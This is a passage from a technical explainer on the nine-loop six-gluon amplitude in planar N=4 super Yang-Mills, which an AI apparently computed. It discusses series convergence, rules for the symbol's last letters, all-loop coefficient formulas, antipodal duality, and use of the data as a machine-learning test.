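| Self-crossing limit, complete | up to 7 |
| Self-crossing limit, singular logarithms only | up to 20 |

The shorter files are easier to use. On the two lines, for example, the nine letters reduce to u and 1 − u, and a computer can evaluate the amplitude by adding up power series.

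Physicists also used each release to build the next one, and the new work sometimes filled gaps in the earlier release. After the seven-loop calculation, the list of weight-11 functions still contained six unknown integers. Dixon and Liu started from that list, and their eight-loop work determined all six, including −16,896 and 9,934,848.

Claude's files on Zenodo extend the first row of the table to nine loops. Physicists can calculate nine-loop versions of most other rows from the complete function. The archive already contains the singular logarithms, which can serve as a direct check.

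The multi-Regge limit offers another check. In this limit, the eight-loop amplitude gives eight functions, one for each power of the large logarithm from 0 to 7. Dixon and Liu also calculated the four functions for the highest powers from a formula valid at every loop order, and the results agreed. Duhr, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Three-Reggeon exchange in N=4 SYM to leading logarithmic accuracy*, describe the derivation of the formula's ingredients from the flux tube as conjectural but consistent with all known results. Nine loops would add nine more functions to compare.

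For work on the symbol, the dataset from He, Jing and Li is enough, but a test of convergence needs Claude's function.

### Convergence

In most quantum field theories, the series in the coupling does not converge. The terms may shrink at first, but the L-loop coefficients eventually grow about as fast as L!, which is faster than the powers of even a very small coupling shrink. The two main causes are renormalons, which arise because the coupling changes with energy, and instantons, which are field configurations that Feynman diagrams don't include. Dixon and Li point out that neither should be a problem here, because the N=4 coupling is the same at every energy and the planar limit suppresses instantons.

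The series should therefore converge if the coupling is small enough. Dixon and Li expect the limit to be g² = 1/16, the same as for the cusp anomalous dimension, because the flux-tube description of the amplitude starts from the same vacuum as the equation for that quantity.

A power series converges out to the nearest point where its function is singular. For the cusp anomalous dimension, that point is g² = −1/16. No physical coupling has a negative square, but the point still controls the series. A much simpler function with a singularity in the same place shows how:

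√(1 + 16g²) = 1 + 8g² − 32g⁴ + 256g⁶ − 2560g⁸ + …

The ratio of each coefficient to the previous one is −16 (1 − 3/(2L)) at order L, which gives −4, −8 and −10 at the second, third and fourth orders. The signs alternate because the singularity is at a negative value. The ratio approaches −16 slowly and is only −13.3 at the ninth order.

The cusp anomalous dimension behaves in much the same way. Its first three coefficients, 8, −26.3 and 190.5, give ratios of −3.29 and −7.24, and the Beisert–Eden–Staudacher equation supplies the later ones. The table compares these ratios with Dixon and Liu's values for the amplitude and the remainder function at u = v = w = 1:

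| Loop order L | Cusp anomalous dimension | Amplitude E | Remainder function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.29 | – | – |
| 3 | −7.24 | −12.64 | −14.01 |
| 4 | −9.84 | −12.25 | −13.18 |
| 5 | −11.31 | −12.73 | −13.42 |
| 6 | −12.16 | −13.20 | −13.75 |
| 7 | −12.72 | −13.58 | −14.03 |
| 8 | −13.12 | −13.88 | −14.26 |

None of the columns has reached −16, but the square-root example suggests how to estimate where they are heading. If the distance from the limit shrinks like 1/L, then L times one ratio minus L − 1 times the previous ratio should be close to the limit. For E at eight loops this gives

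8 × (−13.877) − 7 × (−13.580) = −15.96

and for the remainder function it gives −15.84.

The same assumption predicts the next ratio for E:

[8 × (−13.877) − 16] / 9 = −14.11

The eight-loop value of E at this point is about −47.7 million, so the nine-loop value should be about 674 million. One loop earlier, the same method would have predicted a ratio of −13.882, and the actual ratio is −13.877. The standard format defines the amplitude partly by its value at u = v = w = 1, so anyone can compare that value with this estimate. Both must be normalised with the same constant ρ. Dixon and Liu's choice of ρ differs slightly from the 2019 choice and changes E⁽²⁾ at this point from −π⁴/9 to −π⁴/10.

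A ninth ratio is most useful where the ratios from the first eight loops had not settled. It cannot prove that the series converges, because any finite list of coefficients could continue in any way. On the line (u, u, 1), Dixon and Liu found that the ratios flatten and approach −16 for u between about 0.01 and 100, but behave differently at both ends of the line.

As u goes to 0, the remainder function vanishes and E becomes the exponential of ⅛ Γ(g) E⁽¹⁾, where E⁽¹⁾ is roughly −ln²u. The largest part of the L-loop term is (−ln²u)ᴸ/L!, so its ratio to the (L−1)-loop term is about −ln²u/L. This ratio has no finite limit as u goes to 0, but at any fixed u it shrinks in magnitude as L increases, until the growth of Γ(g) dominates. Each new loop should therefore extend the flat region to smaller u, which can be checked with the nine-loop function.

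At very large u, each ratio approaches a constant, but the constants are not −16 and were still changing at eight loops. The nine-loop data would show whether they are getting closer to −16. Dixon and Li found a similar lack of convergence in the tr φ³ form factor at high energy, but Claude's data does not cover that form factor.

### Rules for the last letters

Physicists have derived some rules for the end of a word and found others by inspecting finished symbols. For each loop order, Dixon and Liu counted how many independent functions are left after one derivative, after two, and so on. Each derivative removes one letter, so these numbers show how many independent endings the amplitude has:

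| Letters in the ending | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops | 7 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 35 | 51 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| 4 | 27 | 77 | 126 | 159 | 162 |
| 5 | – | 54 | 163 | 293 | 384 |

The number of one-letter endings stopped changing at three loops, the number of two-letter endings at five, and the number of three-letter endings at seven. A number that stops changing suggests that the rules behind it hold at every loop order. If the pattern continues, the number of four-letter endings will reach its final value at nine loops, and ten loops will be needed to confirm it. The known rules allow at most 166 four-letter endings, so the nine-loop number should lie between 162 and 166.

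Theory explains only part of the table. The derived rules leave 25 independent two-letter endings, but only 21 occur, which means that the amplitude satisfies four extra relations. One of them is

E^(y_v, y_u) − E^(y_u, y_v) = E^(u, u) + E^(1−u, u) − E^(v, v) − E^(1−v, v)

where E^(x, y) is the function that multiplies x ⊗ y at the end of the symbol. At one loop there are no y letters, so the left side is zero. The symbol contains −u⊗u and −v⊗v but no words ending in (1 − u)⊗u or (1 − v)⊗v, so the right side is −1 + 1 = 0. At nine loops, the same relation connects six functions of weight 16.

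The three-letter endings satisfy three more relations of this kind. Such relations make the next calculation smaller, but a false one would exclude the correct answer from the ansatz. The nine-loop data can test a relation only if the calculation did not assume it, and press accounts do not list the relations Claude used.

For form factors, the counts stabilize at a lower loop order. Dixon and Li found 206 independent seven-letter endings for tr φ³ at both seven and eight loops. For this form factor, the rules found at each loop order also hold at the next.

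Some patterns break only at high loop order. At u = v = w = 1, the amplitude is a combination of zeta values and related numbers, some of them multiplied by powers of π². Through seven loops, all terms without π have one sign and all terms with π² or a higher power of π have the other. At eight loops, one term has the wrong sign. The nine-loop value would show whether this exception is isolated.

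Another pattern at the same point has held so far. After three derivatives, every function from the MHV amplitude is either zero or plus or minus a single number that depends only on the loop order. Dixon and Liu have no complete explanation for this. The nine-loop data will either add another example or show that the pattern was a coincidence of the first eight loops.

### Formulas for every loop order

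A rule for endings makes a calculation smaller, but a formula for a coefficient at every loop order replaces part of the calculation. The clearest examples of such formulas come from seven gluons. *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the seven-gluon symbols from four loops to five. The alphabet has 42 letters, and the five-loop MHV symbol has 31,199,389,998 words, all with integer coefficients.

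The largest coefficients belong to words that repeat one first letter 2L − 1 times and then end in one of three other letters. Up to a sign that depends on the last letter, the coefficient is

c_L = (−1)ᴸ × 4ᴸ⁻¹ × (2L − 3)!!

The double exclamation mark stands for a product of odd numbers, so 5!! = 5 × 3 × 1 = 15, and (−1)!! is 1 by convention. The first five values are −1, 4, −48, 960 and −26,880. Each follows from the one before:

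c_L = −4 (2L − 3) c_{L−1}

For example, c₅ = −4 × 7 × 960 = −26,880. At nine loops the formula gives −132,843,110,400, four orders beyond the known symbol.

He and colleagues found many other sequences, including −1, 2, −12, 120, −1680 for words that start with one letter and then repeat a last letter. At five loops, the usual rules for letters and the symmetries leave four unknowns in the MHV symbol, which can be fixed by either the collinear limit or the sequences alone.

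These formulas are unproven; the team inferred them from the known loop orders and expects them to hold at higher ones. Similar but slightly different sequences exist for six gluons, where the nine-loop data now allows a longer test than the seven-gluon data does. The extra order matters most for complicated words, whose formulas include a polynomial in L. A quadratic polynomial, for example, has three unknown coefficients, so three loop orders determine it and a fourth is needed to test it.

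Dixon and Li found a formula of a different kind for the tr φ³ form factor. It applies to the part of the remainder function with the highest power of ln T at order T. At L loops, this part has words of only L letters instead of 2L, built from two combinations of the usual letters:

H = U/V and K = (1 − W)/V

The words through three loops are few enough to write out:

- Two loops: −HH
- Three loops: −2 KHH − 6 HKH + 4 HHH

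The formula finds the last K in a word and calculates the coefficient from shorter words. If k letters H follow that K, and X stands for everything before it, then

c_L(X K Hᵏ) = 2L c_{L−1}(X Hᵏ) − ξ_k [L!/(L − k − 1)!] c_{L−k−1}(X)

The numbers ξ_k are the same at every loop order and start with ξ₁ = 0, ξ₂ = −2/3 and ξ₃ = 2/3. For the three-loop word KHH, L is 3, k is 2 and X is empty:

1. Removing the K leaves HH, whose two-loop coefficient is −1. The first term is 2 × 3 × (−1) = −6.
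2. The empty word has coefficient 1, and 3!/0! = 6. The second term is −(−2/3) × 6 × 1 = 4.
3. The sum is −2, which matches the coefficient in the list.

A separate formula gives the coefficients of the words that contain no K. Together, the two determine this part of the form factor at any loop order. At nine loops, for example, the coefficient of the word with nine H's is −112,400.

This recursion concerns tr φ³, so Claude's data cannot test it. Dixon and Li noticed the pattern in words they had calculated through ten loops from the flux-tube expansion, so they did not need a nine-loop form factor. The new data is more useful for coefficients that no known expansion provides.

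### Antipodal duality at nine loops

No one has yet derived antipodal duality, which turns the symbol of the tr φ² form factor into that of the amplitude by reversing every word. Agreement at another loop order is therefore evidence for the duality, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the form factor and the amplitude were each obtained.

| Loops | Source of the amplitude | Source of the form factor |
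|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | bootstrap without the duality | bootstrap without the duality |
| 8 | reversed form factor, then extended | bootstrap without the duality |
| 9 | Claude's direct route | bootstrap with a guess based on the duality |

Only the comparison through seven loops was completely independent.

The nine-loop case falls between that and the eight-loop case, because the amplitude does not depend on the duality but part of the form factor does. The equations for the form factor still had to determine about 76,000 unknowns. If the amplitude was not used in those equations, its agreement with the result is real evidence for the duality. Agreement in the part that Claude guessed in advance is weaker evidence.

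A cleaner test would be to recompute the nine-loop form factor without the guess. That would mean solving a system with many more unknowns, but the result could be checked against the answer that is now public.

The constants offer a second test, which Claude's work has not yet used. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu compared the amplitude and the form factor at a point where u and v go to infinity and w = 1. The amplitude there has 16 terms without a factor of π, and all 16 coefficients matched the form factor's after reversal. The same count of possible words at weight 18 gives 28 terms at nine loops. Claude's complete amplitude therefore predicts up to 28 coefficients of the form factor's value, which could be checked by completing the form factor beyond its symbol.

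### Data for machine learning

Groups that train neural networks on these symbols have plenty of words but few loop orders. A network that learns how to go from one order to the next has had only seven steps to learn from, and the nine-loop data adds an eighth.

The nine-loop data is probably more valuable as a test than as training data. A network trained on data through eight loops could predict nine-loop coefficients, and its developers could check them against the computed values. The test would also show whether a network can predict coefficients larger than any in its training data, which was a weakness in the 2024 transformer experiments.

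Researchers can get the form factor's word list from the amplitude through antipodal duality, or train models on the amplitude's own symbols in the dataset from He, Jing and Li.

The test is fair for small networks trained from scratch. It is less reliable for large language models, which may have been trained on the published files, so the next unpublished order is a better test for them.

### Work since September 2026

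As of early December 2026, no papers appeared to have used the nine-loop data, but the methods it supports are in use elsewhere. In *Simplicity of the three-point stress-tensor form factor beyond the planar limit*, Song He (2026) applies rules for last letters to the first nonplanar correction to the tr φ² form factor, which appears at three loops and is smaller than the planar term by a factor of N_c².

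Guan, Mistlberger and Ruf had already calculated the correction from its integrals. He reconstructed it with a bootstrap:

| Condition | Unknowns left in the symbol |
|---|---|
| First letters, symmetry, neighbouring letters and integrability | 261 |
| Last letter | 180 |
| Branch cuts | 101 |
| Collinear limit | 45 |
| Four families of rules for the last three letters | 0 |

The rules in the last row came from the result he was reconstructing, so this was not an independent prediction, but it led to a much shorter formula. The main part is a single combination of 35 polylogarithms of weight six, summed over the six orderings of U, V and W.

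In the planar form factor, 1 − U never appears next to 1 − V, but 468 of the 4,506 words in the correction contain such a pair, always in the last two positions. Even a rule that holds at all nine planar loops may therefore fail when the number of colours is finite.

He's formula is more closely connected to real particles than the nine-loop amplitude is, because it also gives the highest-weight part of the corresponding three-loop QCD correction for a Higgs boson and three gluons. A collider prediction would still need the lower-weight parts, which the N=4 theory does not supply. QCD work on six gluons, such as *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*, is still at two loops, so physicists have no nine-loop QCD amplitude that they could add Claude's result to.
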